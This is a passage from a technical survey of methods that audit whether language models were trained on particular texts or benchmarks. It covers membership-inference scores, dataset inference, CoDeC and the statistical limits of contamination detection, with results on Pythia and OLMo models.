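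They trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For each experiment, they took a pool of up to 100 million texts from C4 and trained every model on a random half. Membership was random, so there was no distribution shift between members and non-members for a test to exploit.

The team first checked how many reference models LiRA needs. Going from 1 to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3% in relative terms, and going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%. Going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%, so they used 128 in the other experiments.

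In the main experiment, each model trained for one epoch, a single pass over its data, as is common in large training runs. The training data contained about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the best ratio for a given amount of computation according to a well-known scaling law.

| Parameters of the attacked model | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
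| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

All seven results beat guessing, and none reaches 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results because the amount of training text grew in proportion to the model's size. They suggest that small differences between training runs or the choice of scaling law may explain the uneven results, but they did not test either idea.

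Repetition made members easier to detect. The AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained for one epoch on its whole dataset, and 0.744 for one trained for two epochs on half of it. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten epochs. At very low false-positive rates, however, LiRA sometimes detected fewer members after later epochs than after earlier ones.

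The AUC also depended on the size of the dataset. For the 140-million-parameter model, it peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 for both much smaller and much larger datasets. With the dataset fixed at about 8.3 million texts, larger models were easier to attack. Many current models train on far more text per parameter than these did. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, saw about 570 tokens per parameter in its first training stage alone. The AUCs in the table may not hold for such a model.

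The verdict on a single text can also be unstable, which an average AUC doesn't show. For many members, LiRA had close to a 50% chance of identifying them correctly. The chance varied with a standard deviation of 0.143 on average, so a different random order of the training data could change a verdict from "member" to "non-member". Texts from late in training were easier to detect, probably because the model had less time to forget them. Long texts and texts with many unusual words also tended to be easier to detect.

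### Detectable texts that nobody could extract

Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data. Of these, 713 were in the training data and 287 were not. A random selection would have contained about 500 training texts, since half of the pool was in the training data.

The team also measured how easily the model would reproduce these texts by giving it the first 50 tokens of each and calculating the probability of the next 50. For the easiest of the 713 members to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the continuation at least once, which implies an extraction probability of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt.

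The two measurements differ because LiRA responds to a change in a text's probability, while extraction depends on the probability itself. Suppose that training on a passage raises the probability of each of its 50 tokens from 0.10 to 0.11. The whole passage becomes about 117 times as likely, which LiRA may detect if the reference models agree closely. But the passage's probability has only risen from 10^−50 to about 10^−48, so no feasible amount of sampling would produce it.

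Conversely, if a model can complete a simple pattern without training on it, LiRA finds no difference between the models trained with and without the text. Membership and extraction results therefore measure different things and can't substitute for each other.

### CheckMIABench

LiRA takes too much compute for almost any outside auditor, so the scores that take less still needed a fair test. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues published one that uses the order of a model's training data. Developers of some open models publish this order, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Because the developers shuffle the data beforehand, the texts just after a checkpoint come from the same distribution as those before it. For that checkpoint, the earlier texts are members and the later ones are non-members.

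For Pythia, the team used the checkpoint at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first epoch. Members came from any earlier step, and non-members from the next 1,500 steps. For OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the team used the checkpoint at step 400,000 and took non-members from steps 401,000 to 452,000. Each test compared 1,000 members with 1,000 non-members. Four kinds of blind classifier, some based on word counts and others on numerical representations of meaning, found no difference between the two groups, with AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on both datasets.

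The membership scores did hardly any better. On five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the AUCs of average loss, the zlib ratio, Min-K% Prob, Min-K%++, ReCaLL and MoPe all fell between 0.487 and 0.513. MoPe adds small random changes to the model's weights and measures the effect on the loss. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 2.5% of members on the smallest model but only 0.6% on the largest. On OLMo 7B, the best result was ReCaLL's AUC of 0.521, with a standard error of 0.013.

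The scores may still carry a weak signal, because an AUC of 0.51 or 0.52 would be hard to distinguish from chance with 2,000 texts, although a signal that weak would be of little use to an auditor. The members came from the whole period before the checkpoint, so the average includes many texts that the model was trained on much earlier and may have largely forgotten. The test also covered typical training text, which in OLMo's case is mostly web text. Wang and colleagues note that the scores may still work on particular subsets, such as the code in the Pile.

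### How OLMo-Detect matched its texts

Shi, Xiang and colleagues examined such subsets in October 2026 with OLMo-Detect, a benchmark that covers nine domains across the three stages of OLMo 2's training. They chose OLMo 2, which comes in sizes of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, because its developers had released the data from all three stages. Pre-training used 4 to 6 trillion tokens, most of them from web pages. Mid-training used a smaller selection of high-quality text, and post-training taught the models to follow instructions.

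For academic papers and some other domains, non-members came from official held-out files. For web pages, code and Stack Exchange posts, they came from material that OLMo 2's developers had rejected, often for low quality. A random sample of rejects would have been lower in quality than the members, so the team took rejects from just below the quality threshold and members from just above it. Web pages, for example, needed a quality score of at least 0.01811, and the non-members averaged 0.01809.

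Next, the team searched the entire training corpus for every 13-gram in each candidate non-member and discarded the candidate if 20% or more of them appeared there. The remaining non-members shared an average of 5.3% of their 13-grams with the training data. No candidate from arXiv, the archive of scientific preprints, passed this filter, so the benchmark does not include arXiv text.

A search program then selected the members, starting with a random set and proposing ten million swaps. It mostly kept swaps that brought the set's word frequencies closer to the non-members'. It also matched dates where they were available. In each domain, the two sets had the same number of texts and almost the same number of tokens, about 217,000. A bag-of-words classifier told the sets apart at about chance level, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.52.

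The team filtered only the non-members for overlap with the training data, much as in MIMIR. Members may therefore contain more stock phrases and boilerplate, which a model predicts well even in texts it hasn't seen. A classifier that only counts words would miss much of this difference. The team also used texts near the quality threshold, so the results for web pages may not hold for better-written ones.

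### Results by method

The team tested 15 methods that need no training on labelled examples, but used the correct labels for a tenth of the texts to tune the settings of several. This favours the methods, because an auditor of a closed model would rarely have such labels. The table gives results for the methods explained in the previous section. The first two columns of figures are averages over all domains and model sizes, and the last two are for the 32-billion-parameter model.

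| Method | AUC, all domains | Members caught at 5% false positives | AUC, web pages | AUC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib ratio | 0.68 | 28% | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| DC-PDD | 0.67 | 26% | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.66 | 26% | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Average loss | 0.65 | 25% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Loss compared with lower-case text | 0.63 | 18% | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Neighbour comparison | 0.59 | 12% | 0.61 | 0.91 |
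| Min-K%++ | 0.56 | 12% | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| CDD | 0.52 | 7% | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Guided completion | 0.49 | 5% | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Multiple-choice quiz | 0.49 | 6% | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| ReCaLL | 0.46 | 8% | 0.53 | 0.02 |

The zlib ratio, one of the oldest methods, has the highest average. Its lead over Min-K% Prob is small, and neither is much better than the average loss from which both derive. Min-K%++ refines Min-K% Prob but did worse overall. Shi, Xiang and colleagues suspect that comparing each token with the rest of the vocabulary removes part of the membership signal. On the conversations used in post-training, however, Min-K%++ was the best method, with an AUC of 0.72. No method was best on every kind of text, and an auditor who does not know which score suits which kind cannot simply choose the best performer afterwards.

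ReCaLL failed more dangerously on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems, where its AUC was 0.02. It separated members from non-members almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order, so an auditor following the method would have flagged the wrong texts as training data. The method assumes that a prefix of unfamiliar text worsens a model's predictions for members more than for non-members. On GSM8K, the prefix consisted of similar problems in the same rigid format, and these served as worked examples that improved the model's predictions for members.

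Learning from labelled examples did not help much either. The best supervised method combined many features of a text's token losses and reached an AUC of 0.68, the same as the zlib ratio. When the team trained it on eight domains and tested it on the ninth, its AUC fell to 0.61. Fine-tuning the model on known non-members, the other approach from the previous section meant to improve existing scores, lowered the average AUC of Min-K% Prob by 0.08.

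GSM8K also provides the clearest comparison between probabilities and sampled text. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the zlib ratio caught 96% of the GSM8K members at a 5% false-positive rate. CDD, which looks for near-identical answers in repeated samples, caught 24%. Guided completion caught 12% and the quiz 6%, close to guessing. The quiz did this poorly even with an advantage over its text-only version, since the team read the probabilities of all the answer letters instead of just the chosen letter. The model clearly held information about these problems that mostly never appeared in the text it wrote.

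### Why GSM8K stands out

The overall AUC of 0.68 is an average of very different results. The zlib ratio's AUC was 0.50 on academic papers and 0.64 on web pages. On GSM8K, it was 0.76 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.89 for the 7-billion model, and 0.99 for both the 13-billion and 32-billion models. The GSM8K members were problems from the official training split, which OLMo 2's developers had deliberately included in mid-training, and the non-members came from the official test split. The experiment shows that scoring access can detect exposure to benchmark questions, but it does not reveal a contaminated test set.

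Shi, Xiang and colleagues could rule out several simple explanations for why GSM8K was easier to detect. The stage of training does not explain it, because Stack Exchange posts also come from mid-training, and the more effective methods had an average AUC of only 0.61 on them, compared with 0.88 on GSM8K. The Stack Exchange members also occur about as often in the training data as the GSM8K problems, six times on average. Repetition alone cannot explain the gap either, since the web pages occurred nine times on average and were still hard to detect. Mathematical content in general is not the explanation, since web pages about maths had an average AUC of 0.57.

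People assembled all the easy domains as maths datasets instead of collecting them from the web. Two sets of post-training problems, one from GSM8K and one from MATH, also had high AUCs. The paper shows this pattern but does not explain it.

Part of the explanation may be that GSM8K problems resemble one another in length, vocabulary and difficulty, so their losses should vary less than those of web pages. Suppose that training on a text lowers its average loss by 0.1 and that losses are otherwise normally distributed. The AUC is then about 0.56 if the standard deviation of the losses is 0.5, and about 0.92 if it is 0.05. A higher AUC on uniform texts therefore does not necessarily mean that the model memorized them more strongly.

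Related training material may also contribute. OLMo 2's mid-training data includes part of MetaMath, a collection of problems rewritten from the training splits of GSM8K and MATH. A count of exact copies would not include these rewritten problems. The GSM8K problems in post-training have a count of only 1.25, but mid-training had already used problems from the same split. The count evidently applies to the post-training version, which puts eight worked examples before each problem.

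A difference between GSM8K's training and test splits is a less likely explanation, because the bag-of-words classifier found almost none and the AUC grew with model size. The result also recurred in OLMo 3, a newer family trained on the same problems, where the best five methods had AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00. Settling the question would require scoring the same problems with a comparable model that had never trained on GSM8K or material derived from it. The paper's other comparison models, from two families outside OLMo, were tested only on web text, where the results again stayed between 0.51 and 0.64.

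### What happens without matching

To measure how much the matching mattered, Shi, Xiang and colleagues built a second version of seven domains. They kept the non-members but drew the members at random from the training data. In this version, the member academic papers were almost nine years older on average than the non-member papers, and the member Stack Exchange posts had about twice as many votes as the non-member posts.

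The models and the non-members had not changed, but the AUCs moved by up to 0.42. On web pages about maths, the AUC of the average loss rose by 0.29, from about 0.53 to 0.82, which on its own might look like a successful attack. On the same texts, the AUC of the zlib ratio fell by 0.31, from about 0.59 to 0.28, which would suggest that it was worse than random guessing. Every method's AUC changed significantly on at least three of the seven domains, and most rose on some domains and fell on others.

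Distribution shift inflated results with WikiMIA, but it can also hide or reverse a real signal, so an auditor cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. The methods that use probabilities most directly were the most sensitive. Eight of the ten likelihood-based methods had a largest change of at least 0.20, while guided completion, the quiz, CDD and the neighbour comparison never changed by more than 0.12, though the first three had little signal to distort.

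### What a hit means

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 texts, 100 of which were in the training data, with a score that flags 20% of those 100 at a 5% false-positive rate. The zlib ratio's detection rate is somewhat higher than this on average on OLMo-Detect and slightly lower, at 18%, on web pages with the largest model. The auditor's score flags 20 texts that were in the training data and 45 that were not, so about 31% of the 65 flagged texts were in the training data.

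In general, if a share b of the texts are members, the true-positive rate is t and the false-positive rate is f, then

share of flagged texts that are members = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

In this example, a flag raises the probability that a text is a member from 10% to 31%. That may justify a closer look, but a flagged text is still more likely to be a non-member. The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence, lowering the probability only from 10% to 8.6%, because 80 of the 935 unflagged texts are members.

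The same calculation gives very different answers for other texts and other starting assumptions:

| Share of texts that are members | Members caught at 5% false positives | Flagged texts that are members | Unflagged texts that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 7% (academic papers, zlib average) | 13% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 31% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 96% (GSM8K, zlib at 32 billion parameters) | 68% | 0.5% |
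| 50% | 20% | 80% | 46% |

A negative result would be strong evidence that a model had not trained on GSM8K, provided that the scores worked as well on that model as on OLMo 2, but it would be almost no evidence that a model had not trained on a particular academic paper. An auditor of a closed model does not know in advance how informative a negative result will be. Testing many items from one benchmark together can make better use of weak signals, because a benchmark's items often enter the training data as a group.

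All these figures also assume that the false-positive rate is 5% for the texts under test. If a difference in style or date raised it to 20%, the score in the first example would flag 20 members and 180 non-members. Members would then make up 10% of the flagged texts, the same share as among all the texts tested, so a flag would provide no evidence of membership.

### The argument from unknown false-positive rates

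Zhang, Das and colleagues turned this problem into a general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). An author who wants to convince a third party, such as a court, that a developer trained a model on a particular work has to show that the membership score would be unlikely if the model had not trained on it. To know how unlikely, the author would need the work's scores from models trained in the same way but without it, which an outsider cannot obtain.

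The usual substitute is to score other texts that the model certainly did not see. This measures a different false-positive rate. Suppose a novel scores higher than 99 of 100 unpublished novels. The model may have trained on it, or the novel may be more conventional and score highly with any competent model. Comparing different novels cannot distinguish these explanations unless the novels are interchangeable apart from whether the model trained on them, and the author has no way to prove that they are.

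Better matching reduces the problem but does not remove it. Even when a blind classifier performs at chance, a language model may respond to differences the classifier missed, such as patterns that word counts cannot capture. The LiRA experiments avoid this weakness because the researchers trained the models themselves and assigned membership at random. The objection also matters less for screening than for proof, since a score with an uncertain false-positive rate can still help an auditor decide which texts to examine first.

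Zhang, Das and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence. One uses canaries, which are random strings that an author adds to a work before publication. The author might draw one string from 1,000 equally suitable candidates, publish it and keep the other 999 private. An auditor later scores all 1,000 with the model. If the model never trained on the published string, each candidate is equally likely to rank first, so the false positive rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. Calculating this rate requires no knowledge of the training data and no retraining. But the method works only if the author added a canary before publication, and a string that appeared only once in the training data may not be memorized well enough to rank first.

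The other kind of evidence is extraction. If a model writes out a long, distinctive passage that was not in the prompt, coincidence is not a plausible explanation, though the model may have learned the passage from a copy or quotation instead of the original work. Extraction needs no preparation by the author, but it misses most members. LiRA correctly identified 713 members in its top 1,000, and an attacker would expect to need at least about 230,000 attempts to extract even the easiest of them.

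## Tests of a whole benchmark

A leaked benchmark often enters the training data as a complete file, so a score too weak to classify any single question may still show that a model was trained on the benchmark when it is combined across all the questions.

### How weak signals add up

Suppose training on a question raises its membership score by an average of 0.1 standard deviations. The AUC for single questions is then 0.53, hardly better than guessing. But the average score of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.032 standard deviations (1/√1,000), so the same increase is 3.2 standard errors. If the auditor knew what average to expect from a model that had never seen the questions, chance alone would produce an increase this large less than once in a thousand tests.

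It is hard to know what average to expect from an uncontaminated benchmark. Averaging reduces random variation between questions, but it leaves any systematic difference between the benchmark and the comparison texts. If the comparison questions are harder by even a tenth of a standard deviation, an uncontaminated benchmark can appear contaminated. Adding questions makes this false positive more likely, because it shrinks the standard error but not the difference in difficulty. Tests of whole benchmarks differ mainly in what they compare the benchmark with.

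### Published order and shuffled orders

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model gives a benchmark a higher probability in its published order than in shuffled orders. The order of the questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary, but a model trained on the published file may have memorized it, which would raise the probability of that order. The auditor joins the questions into one text, adds up the token log-probabilities, then shuffles the questions and repeats the measurement. Although the title says "black box", the test requires access to the log-probabilities the model assigns to a supplied text.

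Every version contains the same questions, so their difficulty, style and date cannot explain a difference in log-probability. If k of m shuffles have a higher log-probability than the published order, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1), as with matched controls.

This p-value is valid if the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the benchmark's creators made the file. If a model was not trained on the file, the published order is then equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 versions. The random canary strings of Zhang, Das and colleagues rely on the same reasoning. Both methods have a known false-positive rate without matched controls.

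The simple version has two practical weaknesses. A p-value of one in a million would take a million passes over the benchmark. A model may also prefer certain orders for reasons unrelated to training, such as orders that happen to put near-duplicate questions side by side, and the published order would have to beat those too. Oren and colleagues therefore cut the file into about 50 consecutive blocks and shuffle the questions within each block. For each block they calculate

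difference = log-probability in published order − average log-probability over the shuffles

A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. The published order now only needs a higher log-probability than the average shuffle, and p-values can become extremely small. But the guarantee becomes approximate and requires enough independent blocks.

To try the test, the team trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and included ten shuffled test sets of roughly 500 to 1,500 questions each. The test missed the three sets that appeared once, which had p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. It detected the three that appeared ten times, with p-values below 10^−10, and the four that appeared 50 or 100 times, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. In another experiment with one to seven copies, the test caught some sets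 at two copies and became fairly reliable at about four.

Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination in released models. They ran 28 tests, checking LLaMA 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL on seven benchmarks each. The only p-value below 0.05 was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They regard this result as borderline because 28 tests of uncontaminated models would produce a p-value that low about 3% of the time.

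Exchangeability probably failed for part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The test flagged 14 of the subject files on GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or on BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers. Neither model can have seen the questions, so the order of these files probably had some pattern that any model could use. For the other 43 files, the combined p-values were 0.014 for LLaMA 2 and 0.011 for Mistral. These are suggestive at most, because filtering the files this way voids the test's guarantee.

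The same problem makes some later positive results hard to interpret. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the order test to models with 7 billion parameters on multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model except the base version of Google's Gemma, at a significance level of 0.001. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If a file keeps those questions together, a model can predict the repeated paragraph more easily in the published order than after shuffling, even if it was never trained on the benchmark.

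A negative result is also limited evidence, because the test detects only a memorized order. If a developer shuffles the questions before training, the model learns no preference for the published order, however often it sees them. The test also misses paraphrases, questions scattered over separate web pages, and source documents such as the Wikipedia articles used in a reading test. Oren and colleagues conclude from their planted test sets that the released models are unlikely to have seen most of these benchmarks more than two to ten times. That conclusion applies only to complete, ordered copies, and it assumes that the released models memorize order about as well as the experimental model did.

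### Comparison with an unseen set

Dataset inference drops the requirement of a memorized order and compares the suspect texts with others from the same source that the model cannot have seen. In the version of Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, the auditor

1. splits both the suspect set and the unseen set into two halves;
2. computes 52 membership scores for every text, including loss, Min-K% Prob, the zlib ratio and comparisons with altered wording or with small reference models;
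3. uses the first halves to fit a linear regression that predicts from these scores which set a text belongs to;
4. applies the fitted weights to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data on average.

The method uses a regression because no single score works on every kind of text. The regression learns which scores help on the text being tested, and testing on separate halves keeps chance patterns in the first halves from counting as a signal.

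Maini and colleagues tested the method on the Pythia models and all 20 parts of the Pile, comparing two sets of 1,000 texts each time. On the 12-billion-parameter model, every comparison of training texts with held-out texts gave a p-value below their threshold of 0.1, and no comparison of two held-out sets did. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough.

The way they combine results helps explain the absence of false positives. They repeat the test with ten random splits and calculate

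p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

This value is never lower than the largest of the ten. If every split gave 0.02, the combined p-value would be 0.18, which would not count as a detection. The rule therefore protects against a chance result in one or two splits, but not against a real difference in style or difficulty, which appears in every split.

The method thus depends on an unseen set that matches the suspect set in everything except membership in the training data. Maini and colleagues suggest that a writer could use unpublished drafts. But these drafts may be less polished than the published text, and that difference could easily affect the probabilities a language model assigns.

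Even choosing the comparison texts at random may not prevent false positives. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected posts by a single blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them. They then ran dataset inference on posts the model had not been trained on, comparing them with other posts it had not been trained on. In all five versions of the experiment, the test wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on the posts, with p-values of 0.002 or lower. A text classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.59.

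Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own topic and vocabulary, and found that the gap tended to widen as they took more passages from each post. The number of independent observations probably matters too, because passages from one post share a subject. A t-test that treats 25 of them as independent will overstate the gap's statistical significance. The same applies to benchmarks with many questions about one document. Zhao and colleagues also warn that an author could falsely accuse a developer by deliberately supplying a mismatched unseen set.

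### Generating the comparison set

Most benchmarks have no unpublished questions to compare with, so Zhao and colleagues generate the unseen set. In their Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, the auditor cuts the suspect documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them, and fine-tunes a generator, Meta's Llama 3 8B, on some of them. The auditor then splits each remaining passage in two and has the generator write a new ending for the first part. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated ones the unseen set.

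Simpler ways of generating text left obvious traces. When GPT-4 models paraphrased the texts, a small neural classifier distinguished real from generated text with an AUC of 0.99, partly because the paraphrases overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". With the fine-tuned generator, the AUC fell to 0.52.

Small differences between real and generated endings can still mislead dataset inference, so the method corrects for them. The auditor trains one classifier to tell real endings from generated ones using only the text, and a second that also uses membership scores from the model under test. If the second classifier does significantly better on new passages, the model's probabilities contain information that the first classifier did not extract from the text, and the auditor attributes this to training on the real endings.

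As with blind baselines, however, the model's scores may reflect differences in style that the text classifier misses. They would then improve the second classifier even if the model had never trained on the text. The method reduces this risk by forbidding negative weights on the membership scores. Generated text tends to be simpler than human writing and therefore to have a lower loss, which is the opposite of what membership would produce. The restriction stops the classifier from using that pattern.

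The method gave a p-value of 0.01 for the blog posts used in fine-tuning and 0.13 for the unseen ones. On 16 parts of the Pile, it classified both the training and the held-out texts correctly at a threshold of 0.05. But four of the held-out sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, and would have been false positives at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

Other methods don't use probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model on one part of the suspect set and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The change was larger for sets that had been in the training data. The method requires permission to fine-tune the model, which some commercial interfaces grant. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes another such test, but excludes cases in which a developer trained on fewer than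 half of the suspect texts.

### When examples stop helping

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, needs no unseen set. A model usually predicts a question better after reading another question from the same benchmark, since the example shows it the format and style. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, reason that a model trained on the benchmark already knows these things, and that the extra text may even disturb its recall. For each item x, the auditor computes

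Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after another item from the benchmark − average log-probability of x alone

The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. It takes two passes per item, and about 100 items give a stable result. ReCaLL also measures the effect of a prefix, but it uses known non-members and scores one text at a time.

Zawalski and colleagues report an AUC of 99.9%, against 89.6% for the zlib ratio and 78.5% for Min-K%. These AUCs measure how well the scores separate whole datasets, so they cannot be compared with AUCs for single texts. The "seen" datasets were parts of the models' training corpora, and the "unseen" ones were benchmarks, news and websites published later. As with WikiMIA, the two groups differ in more than whether the model trained on them. Fine-tuning gives better evidence that training affects the score, because it raised the score above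 90% on every dataset tried, including datasets the model had not seen before.

The score measures familiarity with a type of text. After a model was fine-tuned on some MMLU questions, its score was also high on MMLU questions it had never seen. The scores of OLMo 7B's training datasets nearly reached their final level within the first 2% of training, when the model had probably not yet seen most of the texts being scored. Zawalski and colleagues therefore say that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. They treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and note that unseen datasets can reach 60%, for example when the items are so varied that seeing one doesn't help the model predict another. They recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

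This limitation is serious for a benchmark with an official training split. Developers may legitimately train on that split, which could raise the CoDeC score of a test split that was never in the training data.

Users can easily read too much into a CoDeC score, which does not measure whether a model can recall answers. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) found scores of 45.9% on MATH and 28.2% on GSM8K for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, against 14.9% and 1.3% for Pythia 1.4B. They conclude that a model could solve much of the MATH test set by recall, but both Qwen scores are below 60% and Pythia is a much weaker model.

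They also wrote a version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operations, on which every model scored 0%. These scores are weak evidence that the new version is clean. Its prompts state the new definitions, so seeing another item is likely to help a model with the format even if the model has trained on this version. Zawalski and colleagues also found that added labels and other formatting changes lower the score even on training data.

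### How much exposure a test can detect

None of these methods tells an auditor what share of a benchmark could have been in the training data without the test noticing. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, published in August, derive an estimate. Suppose that a fraction α of m questions was in the training data and that exposure raises a question's score by Δ on average. If the scores of unseen questions have a standard deviation of σ, the separation of the score is

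e = Δ / σ

The average over the benchmark then rises by αΔ. Its standard error is σ/√m, so the rise measured in standard errors is α × e × √m. A test with a 5% false-positive rate requires a result 1.645 standard errors above the clean average. To pass that mark in 80% of audits, the true rise has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, which makes 2.486 in total. The smallest fraction that the test can reliably detect is therefore

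α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

If the scores of seen and unseen questions are normally distributed with equal variance, the AUCs reported for single texts can be converted to e using AUC = Φ(e/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.6 corresponds to e ≈ 0.36. If the clean average is also known, α_min for a benchmark of 1,000 questions is then 2.486 / (0.36 × 31.6), or about 22%. An AUC of 0.9 corresponds to e ≈ 1.81 and lowers α_min to about 4%.

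| AUC for single questions | e | α_min, 100 questions | α_min, 1,000 questions | α_min, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.07 | Not detectable | Not detectable | 35% |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | Not detectable | 44% | 14% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 69% | 22% | 7% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 34% | 11% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 14% | 4% | 1% |

"Not detectable" means that the audit would be underpowered even if every question had been in the training data. An AUC of 0.52 is about the best that any score achieved on typical training text from OLMo 7B in CheckMIABench. With the near-perfect detection of single GSM8K problems in the larger OLMo 2 models, 1,000 questions would be enough to detect an exposed fraction as small as about 2%. Halving α_min requires either twice the separation or four times as many questions, but a benchmark has a fixed number of questions.

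In practice, the auditor has to estimate the clean average from n₀ control questions. Shihab and colleagues account for this by replacing m with

m_eff = 1 / (1/m + 1/n₀)

With 1,000 benchmark questions and 250 controls, m_eff is 200, and the detectable fraction at an AUC of 0.6 rises from 22% to 49%. Without more controls, adding benchmark questions cannot raise m_eff above 250.

A cleverer test of the same scores could do better than a comparison of averages, but not without limit. Shihab and colleagues prove that the power of any test with false-positive rate τ is at most

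τ + ½ √((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1)

where ρ measures how much the model's outputs on seen and unseen questions differ in total, and is always at least as large as e. If ρ is 0.36 and 5% of 1,000 questions were exposed, no test with a 5% false-positive rate can detect the contamination more than about 36% of the time.

The simple formula fails for small audits. A test of it used 12 pairs of texts and models, each made by splitting a corpus at random and continuing to train a small model on one half. In nine pairs, the two halves were similar enough for a fair test. For an exposed fraction of 20%, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 texts to reach 80% power. The actual power was between 1% and 74%, clearly below the target in all nine cases. Reaching 80% power typically required about 1.7 times as many texts as the formula gave.

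In earlier trials of the same kind, the separation e itself had differed little between the calibration texts and new texts. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the normal approximation breaks down with so few texts and that their permutation test is stricter than the formula assumes, though they did not separate the two causes. A planning method that simulates the actual test on calibration scores achieved 79% to 92% power in eight of nine cases. It produced no recommended sample size for the ninth, where the 22 texts recommended by the formula had given 1% power.

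These failures concern a few dozen texts, so they do not directly undermine the figures for 1,000 questions. The larger obstacle for an outside auditor is measuring e, which requires questions known to be in the model's training data and comparable questions known to be absent from it. The value of e also depends on the form of exposure. When the team planted questions in training, e was lower for paraphrases than for exact copies. Without both sets of questions, an auditor can use the table only to see what a negative result would mean for different values of e.

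A positive result does not show the size of the exposed fraction, α, either. Shihab and colleagues also constructed a lower bound on α that requires almost no assumptions about the scores. With 512 texts, the bound did not rise above zero in any of their six settings. They estimate that certifying an exposed fraction of 10% to 20% would take between 3,500 and 79,000 texts in each group.

### Tests on 25 models

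In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (June 2026), Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert tested CoDeC and both forms of dataset inference outside the conditions the methods were designed for. They used 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, 21 of them trained to follow instructions, and datasets the size of ordinary benchmarks. For dataset inference, they counted a p-value below 0.1 as a detection. For CoDeC, they counted a score above 80% as a detection, one below 60% as clean, and anything in between as inconclusive.

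Of 335 outcomes, 201 were correct, or 60%. The table breaks down these outcomes and, like the study, counts inconclusive results as errors. The last row shows how often an auditor who always answered "not trained" would have been right.

| Models and data | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
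| OLMo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, two benchmarks | 18 of 28 | Not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish models, post-training data | 47 of 66 | Not tested | 35 of 66 |
| All | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |
| Always answering "not trained" | 96 of 144 | 28 of 47 | 96 of 144 |

That fixed answer would have been correct 220 times, more often than the three methods together. Only LLM Dataset Inference did better. The 335 outcomes are not independent, because the same few datasets recur with related models, so the percentages would probably change with a different selection.

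LLM Dataset Inference worked best on the Pile, where training and held-out texts come from the same distribution. Its only errors there were on web pages, where it missed the training data in all four Pythia models. Maini and colleagues had correctly identified these pages as training data. The new study used four membership scores instead of 52, which may explain the difference.

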